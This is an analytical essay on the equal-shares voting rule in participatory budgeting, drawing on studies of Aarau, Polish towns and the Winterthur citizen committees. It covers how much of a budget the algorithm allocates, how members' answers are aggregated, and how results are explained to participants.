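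Residents are unhappy to see money left over that could have paid for a project they voted for, and many governments cut the next budget of anyone who underspends. Organisers can carry the money over to the following year, or spend it on a flexible item kept in reserve, as Chicago did with pothole repairs. They can also fund the most popular projects that still fit, which is simple but moves the result back towards the greedy rule. The standard method is to give every voter one more unit of virtual money, as if the budget were larger, and run the count again. The organisers repeat this until no further project would fit into the real budget, or until the next increase would overspend it.

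The Swiss town of Aarau used this method and then added the most popular projects that still fitted the remaining budget. Świecie and Wieliczka, two Polish towns that used equal shares in 2023, skipped that last step, which would have funded one more project in Świecie and three more in Wieliczka.

But if the accounts have to grow a lot before the real money runs out, some voters will have spent much more virtual money than others, and voters will no longer have equal influence on the result. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking everyone to support several projects, as Aarau did by requiring at least three.

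### Projects that vanish when the budget grows

Suppose the same ten voters let the rule allocate only 50 and decide the rest by discussion. Each account now holds 5. A's supporters have 30 together, B's have 25 and C's have 20, so none of these groups can pay for its project. D's four supporters have 20, enough for D, which costs 15. The rule funds only D, which loses when the budget is 100.

| Money given to the rule | Each account | Equal shares funds | Unspent | Greedy rule funds |
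|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | D | 35 | B |
| 75 | 7.50 | C and D | 30 | A and D |
| 80 | 8 | B and C | 10 | A and D |
| 100 | 10 | A and C | 10 | A and B |

D drops out at 80 because B becomes affordable. B has more votes, so the rule funds it first, and that empties the accounts of the four people who would have paid for D. B drops out at 100 for the same reason, because A's six supporters can now afford A. Extra money makes expensive, popular projects affordable, and these use up the money that smaller projects depended on.

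D's supporters don't obviously lose by this, since they get a project worth 15 when the budget is 50, one worth 40 when it is 80, and one worth 60 when it is 100. But whoever proposed D loses, and so does any supporter who liked D better than A, a preference that a yes-or-no ballot cannot record.

Faliszewski and Talmon (2018), in *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods*, named the missing property limit monotonicity. A rule has it if every funded project stays funded when the budget rises by one unit. The definition excludes rises that bring a project within the total budget for the first time, since a very popular newcomer can naturally push others out. All nine rules they checked, including greedy ones, failed. In the example, the greedy rule funds D at 80 but not at 100, so a city can't avoid the problem by going back to that rule. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness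 in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) proves that several other rules also fail.

Running the rule with a larger, virtual budget doesn't remove the instability either, and the instability can make this procedure stop too early. Kraiczy and colleagues describe a real vote in which raising the virtual budget led the rule to select an asphalt project that was too expensive for the real budget. The standard procedure stopped there, with less than 15 percent of the money spent. At a still higher virtual budget, a gravel project replaced the asphalt project and the rule spent 60 percent.

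The size of the steps also matters. With a budget of 50 in the example, accounts of 7 fund only D, while accounts of 8 fund B and C, which together cost 70. An organiser who adds one unit at a time therefore stops at 7 and funds only D. Accounts of 7.50 would have funded C and D for 45.

When a group sets the algorithm's share with a slider, a higher setting can remove projects as well as add them, though the group will probably expect it only to add. Members therefore can't agree on a list and then simply add a little more money. A member may also argue for 40 percent over 50 only because her favourite project drops out in between.

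Organisers can at least make the changes visible. Kraiczy and colleagues simplified the rule so that everyone who pays for a project pays the same amount, and anyone who can't afford that amount pays nothing. This makes it quick to calculate the next budget at which the result might change. A display could use this to mark the points where the list changes (37.50, 75, 80 and 100 in the example) and show which projects drop out at each.

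### Evidence from real votes

In Winterthur, equal shares funded 18 projects from a budget of CHF 190,000. Yang and Bachmann then ran the greedy rule on the same votes and budget. Both rules allocated about the same budget per voter, but equal shares spread it more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, was 0.14 under equal shares and 0.17 under the greedy rule. Members also won more projects each under equal shares.

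The difference of 0.03 is small and comes from a single committee. Equal shares is also designed to spread money evenly, so the comparison confirms that it worked as intended but can't show that its projects were better for the city.

A larger test took place in 2023 in Aarau, where residents proposed ideas and then voted on 33 projects, with CHF 50,000 to spend. In a town with 14,310 eligible voters, 1,703 people voted (*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, 2025). Each voter distributed ten points over at least three projects. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compares the results in Aarau and the two Polish towns with what the greedy rule would have funded from the same ballots.

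| Town | Projects on the ballot | Funded by equal shares | Greedy rule would have funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Świecie | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| Wieliczka | 64 | 30 | 23 |

Pournaras and colleagues report that five districts in Aarau won more projects than they would have under the greedy rule, and that no district won fewer. Flanigan and Volić make a stronger claim, that equal shares funded at least one project in every district, while the greedy rule would have funded only projects in the centre or for the whole city. In both accounts the outskirts gained, but the two probably count districts differently, because Pournaras and colleagues give five districts as 28 percent of the total, which implies 18 districts.

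Funding more projects can still leave just as many voters with nothing, so the share of people who get nothing is a better measure. In Wieliczka, equal shares left 18 percent of voters with no winning project, compared with 28 percent under the greedy rule. It also funded projects in the south of the municipality, where the greedy rule would have funded none. The average gain is much smaller across the 1,274 votes that Papasotiropoulos and colleagues analysed, where the greedy rule left 19.9 percent of voters with nothing and equal shares left 17.6 percent. In votes with very few projects, equal shares left out more people than the greedy rule.

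All of these comparisons apply a second rule to ballots cast under the first, and people might have voted differently under the second. There are signs of this in Aarau, where the average proposal asked for 14 percent of the budget, about half the usual figure in 345 earlier votes elsewhere. Organisers had told residents that expensive projects would struggle to win. If the town had announced the greedy rule, people might have proposed more expensive projects, and the greedy result might have been different.

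### Which rule voters find fairer

Pournaras and colleagues also surveyed Aarau's residents before and after the vote. The share who preferred equal shares to the greedy rule rose from 54 to 80 percent, and the share who thought it fairer rose from 45 to 89 percent. Even supporters of "Wild bees' paradise", the most popular project not funded under equal shares, preferred equal shares, although people who switched to the greedy rule after the vote tended to be supporters of that project.

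The rise is large, but part of it may come from the questions, because the first survey showed people a made-up example and the second showed them the actual results in Aarau. The second survey also went only to people who had volunteered an email address. However, only 41 percent of its respondents found it fair that popular projects have a hard time under equal shares. Many residents apparently like the overall result but dislike this effect.

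In Winterthur, 62 percent of the members who answered rated equal shares "very fair" and 23 percent "somewhat fair", but they were not comparing it with the greedy rule. In an experiment with a fictional city budget, participants also found equal shares fairer, according to an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, a blog on governance research. The three findings are consistent but not independent, because Joshua Yang, who helped design the Winterthur tool, is an author of all three studies.

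### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to equal shares is that it is complicated. After the Aarau vote, 53 percent of respondents said they understood how it calculates the winners. Pournaras and colleagues reply that people do not need the details, because seeing the two results side by side was enough to persuade most of them, and explaining the method added only about five percentage points. This answers the concern that people won't accept the method, but not the concern that they won't be able to spot mistakes.

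Making the count repeatable helps more. *Method of Equal Shares* (2023), a free online tool, lets anyone with the voting file rerun the count on their own computer and try different versions of the method and ways of spending leftover money. If a city publishes its anonymised ballots, any resident can check the count or rely on a neighbour to do it.

A more serious objection is that equal shares can reject a project that very many people want. In Aarau, "Wild bees' paradise" came third, with the support of a third of the voters, but it would have taken 40 percent of the budget, so equal shares funded several cheaper projects instead. In Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze, equal shares would have left 97 percent of voters with nothing. A sports facility that cost the entire budget of 310,000 had 403 supporters, and a plant sculpture that cost 6,000 had 11. Equal shares would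 have funded the sculpture, because its supporters could pay for it from their own accounts, and the sports facility would then no longer have fitted the budget.

Papasotiropoulos and colleagues call this the Helenka paradox and discuss three remedies. A city can run both rules and choose the result that more voters prefer according to their ballots. It can cap the cost of a single project, since they saw no obvious cases of the paradox when every project cost at most 30 percent of the budget. Or it can use their own variant, which lets supporters overspend their accounts on a project with very broad support. In Helenka, this variant would have funded the sports facility. Across the 1,274 votes, it left 16.2 percent of voters with nothing, slightly fewer than equal shares did. But it failed a strict test of proportionality in about 5 percent of the votes, while equal shares never failed it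 and the greedy rule failed it in 26 percent.

A town might also struggle to manage so many small projects. By the end of 2024, Aarau had completed 9 of its 17, extended the deadline for 5 and given up on 3, mostly because they were not feasible or cost too much. Pournaras and colleagues take this as evidence that having more winners does not overload anyone. That claim is hard to judge without knowing how many of seven larger projects the town would have finished in the same time.

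Voters may also learn to mark only their top priorities. Flanigan and Volić point out that proportional rules can encourage this, because a voter who leaves out a project that will win anyway saves her virtual money for something else. But the project could lose if others do the same. In the ten-voter example, A needs all six of its supporters, so it would lose if one of them left it out.

The smaller the share of the budget the rule controls, the more supporters an expensive project also needs, and the more it depends on the discussion. Several Winterthur projects asked for CHF 40,000. If 37 voters share CHF 380,000, each has about CHF 10,300, and four supporters with full accounts can pay for such a project. If the committee gives the rule only CHF 190,000, each voter has about CHF 5,100, and the project needs eight such supporters.

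## Deciding how much of the budget the algorithm allocates

The Winterthur committee let the equal shares algorithm allocate CHF 190,000, half of its budget. In the two previous rounds, the members had agreed on every grant without the algorithm, by talking first in small groups and then all together. *Partizipativ fördern. Gemeinsam lernen* (Stauffiger, 2025), a report on the first three rounds by SKKG, which funds the grants, describes the partial switch to equal shares as the biggest change the organisers had yet made to how the committee decides.

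### The 2024 meeting

Thirty-five of the 37 members, 22 women and 13 men aged between 20 and 82, came to the final workshop. The display showed one bar for each shortlisted project's votes and another for its cost. Moving the slider, which ran from zero to CHF 380,000, changed which projects were highlighted as winners. The organisers had set the default to an even split between voting and discussion. According to Yang and Bachmann, the members considered other positions but decided early in the conversation to keep the default.

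Equal shares then funded 18 projects. The members confirmed that list with one small cut and allocated the remaining money through discussion, which added 17 projects. These counts come from Yang and Bachmann. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, instead give 17 for the algorithm and 18 for the discussion. Yang and Bachmann's counts are probably right, because their paper lists the 17 discussed projects by name, with the points each one received.

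Seven of the 17 discussed projects would have won on the online votes anyway, so if the committee had let the algorithm allocate the whole budget, about ten of the 35 funded projects would have been different.

Discussion also let members give a project less than it asked for, whereas equal shares either funds a project at its stated cost or leaves it out. The 17 discussed projects had asked for CHF 293,900 in total, including two requests for CHF 40,000 each. But the largest grant in the whole round was CHF 30,000, and all 35 grants came to CHF 381,500, so the members must have cut the discussed requests by about a third. The discussed half of the budget therefore reached more projects than it otherwise could have, but some of them had to manage with much less than they had planned for.

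In the survey afterwards, 81 percent of respondents would keep the even split between voting and discussion in future rounds, 15 percent wanted a larger part for voting, and 3 percent wanted a larger part for discussion. At most 35 people answered, so the 3 percent is one person. In the same survey, 85 percent rated equal shares "very fair" or "somewhat fair".

These figures are good evidence that the members liked equal shares and liked combining it with discussion, but much weaker evidence that they liked the slider. Everyone had just used an even split and nobody had tried another, so members may have preferred 50:50 because it was familiar. Yang and Bachmann also note that the written comments hardly mentioned the freedom to choose the split. Members praised the mixture itself, and one found it nice that "half of the budget is distributed automatically".

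It is unclear whether the algorithm saved any time. According to Stauffiger's breakdown of members' hours, the decision meeting took seven hours both in 2023, without an algorithm, and in 2024, with one. But the committee had 12 members in 2023 and 37 in 2024, and the larger group would probably have needed more than a day to talk through the whole budget. Members also disagreed on whether the process should take less time, with several wanting fewer group discussions and others wanting more time to decide.

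### What the slider did not reach

A committee that set the slider to zero would still have relied on two algorithms for the half that its members discussed. One formed the discussion groups, and the other turned the groups' opinions into a list of winners.

Yang and Bachmann call the method that cut the map of members into wedges radial clustering. In detail, it works in five steps:

1. Take each member's online votes on all the projects, which form a long row of yeses and noes.
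2. Reduce each row to two numbers by principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which the members' votes differ most. Each member now has a position on a flat map.
3. Calculate the angle at which each member lies, seen from the average position.
4. Divide the circle into six wedges of 60 degrees, then shift the borders until every wedge holds six or seven people. These are the like-minded groups.
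5. For the second round, build six new groups from members of different wedges.

The angle in step 3 is

θ = arctan[(PC2ᵢ − mean(PC2)) / (PC1ᵢ − mean(PC1))]

where PC1ᵢ and PC2ᵢ are the horizontal and vertical positions of member i. A member who lies two units to the right of the centre and one unit above it has an angle of arctan(1/2), or about 27 degrees. A member two units to the left and one unit below has the same ratio, so the program must also look at the signs to place her on the opposite side, at about 207 degrees.

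The designers chose this method partly because members can see the map and understand how it is divided into groups. More precise clustering methods tend to produce uneven groups or leave out people with unusual views. However, two numbers cannot capture all the information in more than fifty votes. Grouping by angle also ignores distance from the centre, so a member near the centre, who agrees a little with everybody, can land in the same group as someone with strong views.

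The like-minded round was meant to give niche interests a hearing before the whole committee moved towards compromise. In both rounds, every group ranked five projects, giving five points to the first, four to the second, and so on down to one. The organisers added up the points from both rounds and funded the projects with the highest totals until the money ran out. This is the greedy rule again, applied to the rankings of twelve groups instead of individual ballots. Stauffiger also mentions a final discussion among all the members, so they may have been able to correct the totals.

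The type of group affected which projects won. An open-air project called "lauschig" received no points in the like-minded round and ten in the mixed round, while a project called "Cashflow" received seven in the like-minded round and two in the mixed round. The CHF 190,000 would have gone to 14 projects costing CHF 13,350 on average if only the like-minded round had counted, and to 10 projects costing CHF 18,990 on average if only the mixed round had counted. With so few projects, that difference in average cost could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

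The mixed groups largely repeated the online vote. Their points closely followed the number of votes (p = 0.0005), whereas the link was weak in the like-minded groups (p = 0.09). Yang and Bachmann suggest that people with different tastes found it hard to agree and resorted to voting, and observers saw more mixed groups than like-minded groups putting sticky notes on their favourites. If that is right, a committee that already counts votes gains little new information from mixed groups, at least about which projects to fund. Members were also more comfortable in the like-minded groups, where 83 percent found it easy to reach a decision and 76 percent thought the decision reflected their preferences, compared with 65 and 55 percent in the mixed groups.

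Comfort is a doubtful measure, because people who already agree should find deciding easy. The mixed groups also met second, when members were more tired and had already made their case once. Still, the grouping affects the result, so the organisers could have taken a few minutes to ask members how many rounds to hold in like-minded groups.

The share of the budget that the algorithm allocates also limits what a committee discusses. In the 2024 process, once equal shares had funded the most popular projects, the members had no reason to compare them with the rest. Yang and Scheurer list as one weakness that the committee concentrated on borderline cases and scrutinised the favourites together only when it reviewed the finished list.

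### One rule for the whole budget in 2025

Some members in 2024 had also been unsure whether to support projects that suited their own tastes or to judge on behalf of the city. Stauffiger reports that one asked why the committee had drawn up shared criteria if people then decided individually. The organisers and Yang redesigned the process for the next committee to include both roles.

For that committee, 250 names were drawn by lot from the city's register. Forty-two people accepted and 38 stayed. In November 2024 they spent a day and a half agreeing on eight "impact fields", the kinds of effect they wanted their grants to have. The organisers published the fields in the call for projects, so applicants knew what the committee was looking for. In an online exercise, each member then distributed 15 points over the fields to show how important each one was.

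The members also said what share of the budget should follow the groups' judgements about the fields and what share should follow individual votes. Their answers for the fields' share ranged from 20 to 80 percent, with a mean of 49.5, a median of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.5, and the committee used an even split. This left CHF 190,000 of virtual money to allocate by field, which the weights divide roughly as follows.

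| Impact field | Weight | Virtual budget (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and learning | 19% | 35,700 |
| Community and connection | 18% | 33,900 |
| Public space and accessibility | 15% | 28,200 |
| Emotional impact | 13% | 24,500 |
| Support for newcomers | 11% | 20,700 |
| Audience creativity | 10% | 18,800 |
| Nature and environment | 9% | 16,900 |
| Tradition and history | 6% | 11,300 |

The weights add up to 101 because of rounding.

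Thirty-six members attended the decision day on 1 March 2025 to consider 121 proposals. In the morning they worked in groups, one for each field, and each group gave points to the projects that best served its field. Everyone took part in two fields. Fields with more weight had larger groups and more points to give. In the afternoon each member individually distributed 20 points over at least three projects. The organisers entered all the points into the program, which allocated the whole CHF 380,000.

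Yang and Scheurer call the rule Komitee Equal Shares, or committee equal shares. It treats each field as if it were an extra voter with a large account:

1. Open the accounts. If r is the fields' part of the budget B, each of the n members starts with (1 − r) × B/n, and each field starts with r × B times its weight, divided by the sum of all the weights.
2. Convert the points that each account holder gave to a project into a number between 0 and 1, written û.
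3. For each project, add up the support S, which is the sum of every account's remaining money multiplied by its û for that project.
4. Among the projects whose support is at least as large as their cost, fund the one with the most support.
5. Split its cost among the supporters in proportion to what each contributed to S, and deduct the payments.
6. Start again, and stop when no project has enough support.

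Suppose a project costs CHF 12,000. One field has CHF 20,000 left and a û of 0.5 for the project, so it contributes 10,000 to the support. Two members have CHF 5,000 each and a û of 0.4, so each contributes 2,000. The support is 14,000, which is enough to cover the cost. The field pays about CHF 8,570 and each member about CHF 1,710.

Besides adding accounts, the committee's rule can reject projects that standard equal shares would fund, and it can fund projects in a different order. If the same project cost CHF 15,000, the committee's rule would reject it because its support is only CHF 14,000. The standard rule would let the same three supporters fund it, since they have CHF 30,000 between them and each can pay as much as she has left. The standard rule first funds the project with the lowest price per unit of utility, while the committee's rule first funds the project with the most money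 behind it, so a large field account can move the projects it supports towards the front.

Yang and Scheurer describe the procedure as "unequal shares" and consider it debatable whether it is still proportional. They guarantee that no account overspends and that each funded project's supporters pay for it in full. The committee's version may not give minorities the formal protection that comes with equal shares.

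The large accounts do not give a few people much more power than the rest, because group sizes followed the weights. The account for curiosity and learning held nearly seven times as much as a member's account, but more people shared in directing it.

The rule funded 43 projects for CHF 378,901. Yang and Scheurer compare this with two results that they calculated with the greedy rule.

| How the points become winners | Projects | Average grant (CHF) |
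|---|---|---|
| Committee equal shares, individual and group points | 43 | 8,812 |
| Greedy rule, individual points only | 35 | 10,855 |
| Greedy rule, group points only | 33 | 11,476 |

The first row differs from the others in both the rule and the points it counts, so the comparison can't show the effect of combining individual and group points. The extra projects probably come mostly from the rule, since equal shares also funded more and cheaper projects than the greedy rule did in Aarau.

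Yang and Scheurer also scored how well each set of projects served the eight fields. The actual result scored 86.0, and the other two sets scored 71.0 and 68.5. But the score appears to be a sum over projects, and all three sets average about 2 per project, so the actual result scored higher mainly because it had more winners. The mix of fields stayed close to the committee's weights in all three sets, even the one that counted only individual points. The individual voters had already seen the groups' work, which may have guided them towards the same priorities.

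### More control or less

The two committees controlled different things.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money that went through the rule | CHF 190,000 | CHF 380,000 |
| What the members set | One slider | The split between individuals and fields, and eight weights |
| Whether they could see the winners when they set it | Yes | No |
| How they settled it | Open discussion, starting from a default | Online answers from each member |
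| What discussion could affect | The half outside the rule, plus cuts or vetoes on the rule's list | The whole budget, through the groups' points |

The evidence that members gained control in 2025 is in the second and last rows. Members helped write the rule, and the groups judged popular projects alongside the rest before the count, whereas in 2024 members could only review popular projects afterwards. One funded project, a puppet theatre's bicycle tour, cost CHF 14,893. It received 37 points from 17 individuals and 26 points from the groups, and would not have been funded with either alone. Of the 32 members who answered the survey, 22 were satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection, 8 were rather satisfied and 2 were rather dissatisfied.

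However, the rule now allocated the whole budget, so by the definition used so far, the algorithm's share had risen from 50 to 100 percent. Members chose the balance between two kinds of points, but nobody asked them whether a program should use those points to allocate all the money. They also gave up the bargaining that the 2024 committee could do at the end, when it could weigh projects against each other and settle on a list. Members could try other settings on the results page afterwards, but the outcome changed only if the group formally agreed.

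The effect of a weight is also harder to foresee than that of a slider that shows the winners, but this has one advantage. In 2024 the list of winners was on the screen, so anyone could choose a split that rescued a favourite project. In 2025 this was impossible because members set the split before anyone had cast the points that counted.

The even split between individuals and groups also gave the groups more than an equal influence, because members saw the groups' points before distributing their own. When a project had one standard deviation more support from groups other than a member's own, the odds that she gave it points were 2.94 times as high. The same increase in her own online rating of the project, made before the meeting, raised the odds only 1.69 times. Some members also moved their points away from projects that already looked safe. One felt that the individual voices were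 "somewhat lost" next to the fields. Yang and Scheurer suggest that where independence matters, organisers should collect the individual votes before showing the groups' decisions.

So the 2025 committee had more say over how the rule worked and less over how much of the money it allocated. An organiser could offer both kinds of control by first asking what share of the money any rule should allocate, allowing zero as an answer, and then asking about the weights. The separate question is worth the extra minute because a member might think the fields' weights excellent and still want CHF 50,000 kept back for projects that the committee wants to argue about.

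Stauffiger reports that the foundation has approved three rounds after the 2025 one, so another committee was due to decide in 2026. How that committee divided its budget does not seem to be public.

### Discussion, mean or median

In 2025 the method of combining the answers hardly mattered, because the mean and the median differed by half a percentage point, or CHF 1,900. A committee with more lopsided views should choose a method before anyone knows the answers.

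Discussion, the method used in 2024, is the only one in which members hear each other's reasons. Someone may point out that giving the rule a large share leaves only borderline projects to discuss, and others may change their minds. But confident speakers have more influence, and the first number mentioned tends to become the reference point. The only person who wants a share of zero will also find it awkward to say so publicly.

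The mean gives every answer equal weight. With 38 members and CHF 380,000, this amounts to each member controlling CHF 10,000 and deciding how much of it the algorithm allocates. A member who answers 60 percent gives the algorithm CHF 6,000. If she answers 100 percent instead, the algorithm's part of the budget grows by CHF 4,000.

If the mean of members' answers sets the algorithm's share of the budget, members can gain by exaggerating. When the mean is expected to end up near 50 percent, a member who wants 60 does best to claim 100, and one who wants 40 does best to claim zero. Once enough members realize this, the mean no longer measures what they want.

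Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate. The organiser sorts the 38 answers from lowest to highest and takes, for example, the 20th. If a member's answer is 60 percent and the 20th answer is lower, raising hers to 100 doesn't change the result. She can change it only by answering below the 20th answer, but that would lower the algorithm's share when she wants to raise it.

The organiser has to name one position in the ordered list of answers and use the answer there. If the organiser instead averages the two middle answers, as many people would and spreadsheets do, a member can move the result by misstating her preference. Suppose there are 38 answers, and the 19th is 40, the 20th is 60 and the 21st is 80. The average of the middle two is 50. If the member who answered 60 claims 80 instead, the average becomes 60, which is what she wanted.

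Duncan Black showed in 1948 that no other position can beat the median in a majority vote, and Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that choosing the median gives no member a reason to misstate her preferred position. Both results require single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member has one favourite share and likes other shares less the further they are above or below it. She may mind a share that is too high much more than one that is too low.

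A display that shows the winners can break this condition, because equal shares can drop a project when the budget grows. In the earlier example with ten voters, project D wins when the rule's budget is 50 or 75, loses to B at 80, and A replaces B at 100. Take a member who loves D, likes A almost as much and cares little for B. She would most like the rule's budget to be 75, would accept 100, and would hate 80. Suppose two others answer 80 and 100. If she honestly answers 75, the median is 80, the worst outcome for her. She does much better by claiming to want 100, which makes the median 100.

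Asking members before anyone has seen a list of winners makes the condition more plausible, because they then think about voting and discussion in general. It still might not hold for everybody. A member could reasonably think that a committee should either decide everything by vote or discuss everything, and that a mixture is worse than either because it shields the favourites from scrutiny.

The median also has a drawback, because it ignores how far the outvoted members' answers are from the result. Suppose 20 members answer 50 percent and 18 answer zero. The median is 50, as it would be if those 18 had answered 49. The mean is about 26, which partly accommodates the 18.

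A committee can protect such a minority without bringing back the incentive to exaggerate, because Moulin's result also covers other fixed places in the line of answers. If the organiser takes the 13th lowest of 38 answers, at least 26 members, just over two thirds, have asked for that share or more. In the example, the 13th answer is zero, so the algorithm gets nothing. The place chosen determines how much support is needed to give money to an algorithm, and the committee can discuss this openly before anybody writes down a number.

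A practical order would be to discuss the arguments first, without a display, then collect answers in private, and then announce the answer at the agreed place. The display could come last, so that members see what they have chosen before the count becomes final. But if they are then allowed to move the slider again, the result again depends on who speaks first and whose favourite project is at the margin of being funded.

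### The pull of the starting position

The 2024 organisers presented 50:50 as the default, and the committee kept it. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that the default may have biased the choice. People often keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they read it as advice, and that advice is probably especially persuasive when they like and trust the organisers.

The 2025 answers came from different people and centred on 50, but they may not be independent support for the even split. People with no firm opinion tend to choose the middle of the scale, and the previous year's committee had also chosen 50. In the survey after the 2025 decision, members on average wanted 48.4 percent of the budget to follow the groups, whether or not they felt their own influence had been strong. Yang and Scheurer read this as a shared belief that parity is fair, but the result would look much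 the same if most members had simply endorsed the arrangement they had just used.

A small experiment could separate the effect of the default from the members' own opinions. Each member answers privately on her own phone. The slider starts at 30 percent for a randomly chosen half of the members and at 70 percent for the rest. If the starting position has no effect, the two halves should give about the same average answer.

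The number of people needed in each half follows from a standard formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

SD is the standard deviation of the answers, and d is the smallest difference the organiser wants to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding an effect when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With the 2025 standard deviation of 14.5 and a difference of 10 points, n is about 33.

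Ten points is a sensible threshold. In Winterthur, it is worth CHF 38,000, or about four average grants from 2025. Because the slider's starting positions are 40 points apart, a ten-point difference would also mean that the answers shifted by a quarter of that distance.

One committee of 38 members is too small for this test, because with 19 people in each half the organiser could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. Two successive committees of that size would be enough. The standard deviation in this calculation comes from a slightly different question, about the balance between individuals and fields. If answers about the algorithm's share varied more, with a standard deviation of 20, each half would need about 63 people.

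The test depends on members answering privately. If they settle the share aloud, they influence each other, so the whole committee counts as one observation, and comparing two defaults would take dozens of committees.

An organiser who can't run the experiment can still remove the slider's starting position by having members type a number in an empty box instead. Some will type 50 because it is a round number, so the organiser can also ask for the lowest and highest shares each member would accept. A member who answers 50 but would accept anything from 20 to 80 has no strong view, unlike one who would accept only 45 to 55.

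## Showing participants how the result was reached

After the count, members want to know why some projects won and others lost. An organiser can disclose four things, which are useful to different people. In the ten-voter example, where equal shares funded projects A and C, they look like this.

| What the organiser discloses | In the example | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Each voter has 10 to spend on projects she supports, and the most popular affordable project goes first | Every member, ideally before voting |
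| The code and the ballots | The program and a file with the ten ballots | Anyone who can run a program, and people who trust that person |
| The reasons for this result | Who paid for A and C, and how much each voter had left | Anyone who can add |
| What would have changed it | With one supporter fewer, A would have lost | Members who wonder if their vote mattered, and applicants who want to try again |

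Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, calls the publication of code and data "transparency in process" and a justification that people can follow "transparency in rationale". Boehmer argues that code and data mainly help experts. Even participants who know the rule may not understand the result, because few people would predict the effects of its details. For instance, a losing project can sometimes win if one of its supporters abstains. In the example, voter 1 supports both A and B, and B loses. If she had abstained, A's remaining supporters could not have paid for A, and the other four supporters of B could have paid for B.

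### Priceability and the voting receipt

The most practical way to give reasons is a voting receipt, which shows what each voter's part of the budget paid for. Receipts rely on a property called priceability, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019). A result is priceable if voters with equal budgets could have paid for exactly the winners. According to *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), there must be some way to give every voter an account of the same size and assign payments so that:

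- no voter spends more than her account holds;
- voters pay only for options they support;
- the payments for each winner add up to its price, and losers receive nothing;
- the supporters of a losing option have no more money left between them than it costs.

*Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020) extends the definition to projects with different costs. Equal shares always gives a priceable result because the count itself produces the payments.

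The greedy result in the example, A and B, fails the test. Together they cost 100, and only voters 1 to 6 support either of them, so each account would have to hold at least 16.67. Voters 7 to 10 would then have at least 66.67 between them, more than twice the cost of C, which lost.

*Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (2023) applies the test to real elections on Polkadot, a blockchain network. Electing the candidates with the most approvals failed it every time. In more than three quarters of the elections, the supporters of at least one losing candidate held over seven times the price of a seat.

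Under equal shares, voter 7's receipt would look like this.

| Voter 7 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Account at the start (the same for all ten voters) | 10.00 |
| Project C: cost 30, split equally among 4 supporters | −7.50 |
| Left at the end | 2.50 |
| Projects you supported that lost | none |
| If you had not supported C | C would still have won |

The last line is true because voters 8, 9 and 10 could have paid 10 each. Voter 1's receipt would show that all 10 went to A, and that B and D lost because their supporters had nothing left. It would end by showing that without her support A would have lost and B would have won. A payment therefore does not measure influence, since voter 7 paid for a project that would have won anyway, whereas voter 1's support decided the result. Boehmer recommends telling citizens how close a decision was and what would have changed it, even when no full explanation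 is available.

### What a receipt can't prove

A receipt can add up even if the payments were not split as the rule requires. If voter 7 had paid nothing and the other three supporters had paid 10 each, the result would still pass the test. The figure of 7.50 comes from the rule's equal split, so the receipt should mention the split.

Other results can also pass this test. With accounts of 10, B and C together are priceable, and so are C and D. An organiser who preferred B to A could therefore announce B and C and give every voter a valid receipt. Only someone who reran the count with the announced rule would notice. An organiser therefore needs to provide receipts, so that voters can check that the result treats them fairly in one particular sense, and make a recount possible, so that they can check that the rule gives that result.

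Voters most need to know how much everyone else started with. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026) point out in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* that payments can explain any result if the accounts may differ in size. In the example, every receipt for the greedy result would add up if voters 1 to 5 started with 18 each, voter 6 with 10, and voters 7 to 10 with nothing.

Boehmer and colleagues start from a finished result and work out how large each voter's account would have to be to explain it. Very unequal accounts suggest that some voters had more influence than others. The method works even if nobody knows how the result came about, so a committee could use it to audit projects that it chose through discussion. The researchers developed it for options that all cost the same, and write that it extends to different costs.

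### The Winterthur receipts of 2025

In 2025 the Winterthur committee gave its members and its impact fields receipts listing points and spending by project. The organisers also projected a table of results that showed how much of each winner's cost came from individuals and how much from the fields. Yang and Scheurer illustrate this with a theatre project funded 60 percent by individuals and 40 percent by the field for newcomers. On the same page, members could move sliders to see which projects would win with a larger budget or a different balance between individuals and fields. The sliders showed the group what would have changed the result, but not whether a member's own vote had mattered.

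The table also had a score column showing each project's total points. The organisers included it because people want to see which projects are most popular. But the rule does not choose winners by score, since a cheap project needs less support than an expensive one. One member noticed that some colleagues had missed this and that points were "sometimes distributed arbitrarily" as a result.

The receipts also explained winning projects better than losing ones. Yang and Scheurer describe their rule as priceable, but it can reject a project whose supporters have enough money between them if they gave it too few points. In that case, the organisers can't tell the applicant that the supporters ran out of money. They would have to explain the points, which is harder to do on one line.

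The survey asked members whether the algorithm had influenced their decisions. Of the 32 respondents, 10 (31 percent) said yes, 7 (22 percent) gave mixed or unsure answers, and 15 (47 percent) said no. These answers do not show how well members understood the method, because a member could understand it and still vote as she would have anyway, or change her vote because she misunderstood it.

The written comments are better evidence, although they don't show how common each view was. Some members found the tables clear. One found the final results "not particularly comprehensible", one wanted a better explanation of the software, and one asked the organisers to remember that committee members were laypeople. Another did not quite understand the method but was glad that "somehow everything was taken into account". The schedule did not help, because the organisers entered the last votes at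 about four in the afternoon, and the results and receipts came under time pressure at the end of a long day.

Organisers can test members' understanding by giving each of them a made-up receipt after the practice round and asking why the project lost and whether one more supporter would have saved it. In the Aarau survey, people only reported whether they understood equal shares, so nobody knows how many would have passed such a test.

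### Whether trust without understanding is control

Yang and Scheurer conclude that trust in the principle of balance can matter as much as detailed understanding. This seems reasonable, because the members had chosen the fields, the weights and the split themselves and could leave the arithmetic to a program. Several also found this a relief, and one wrote that the method took away the pressure of having to do everything "right and fairly".

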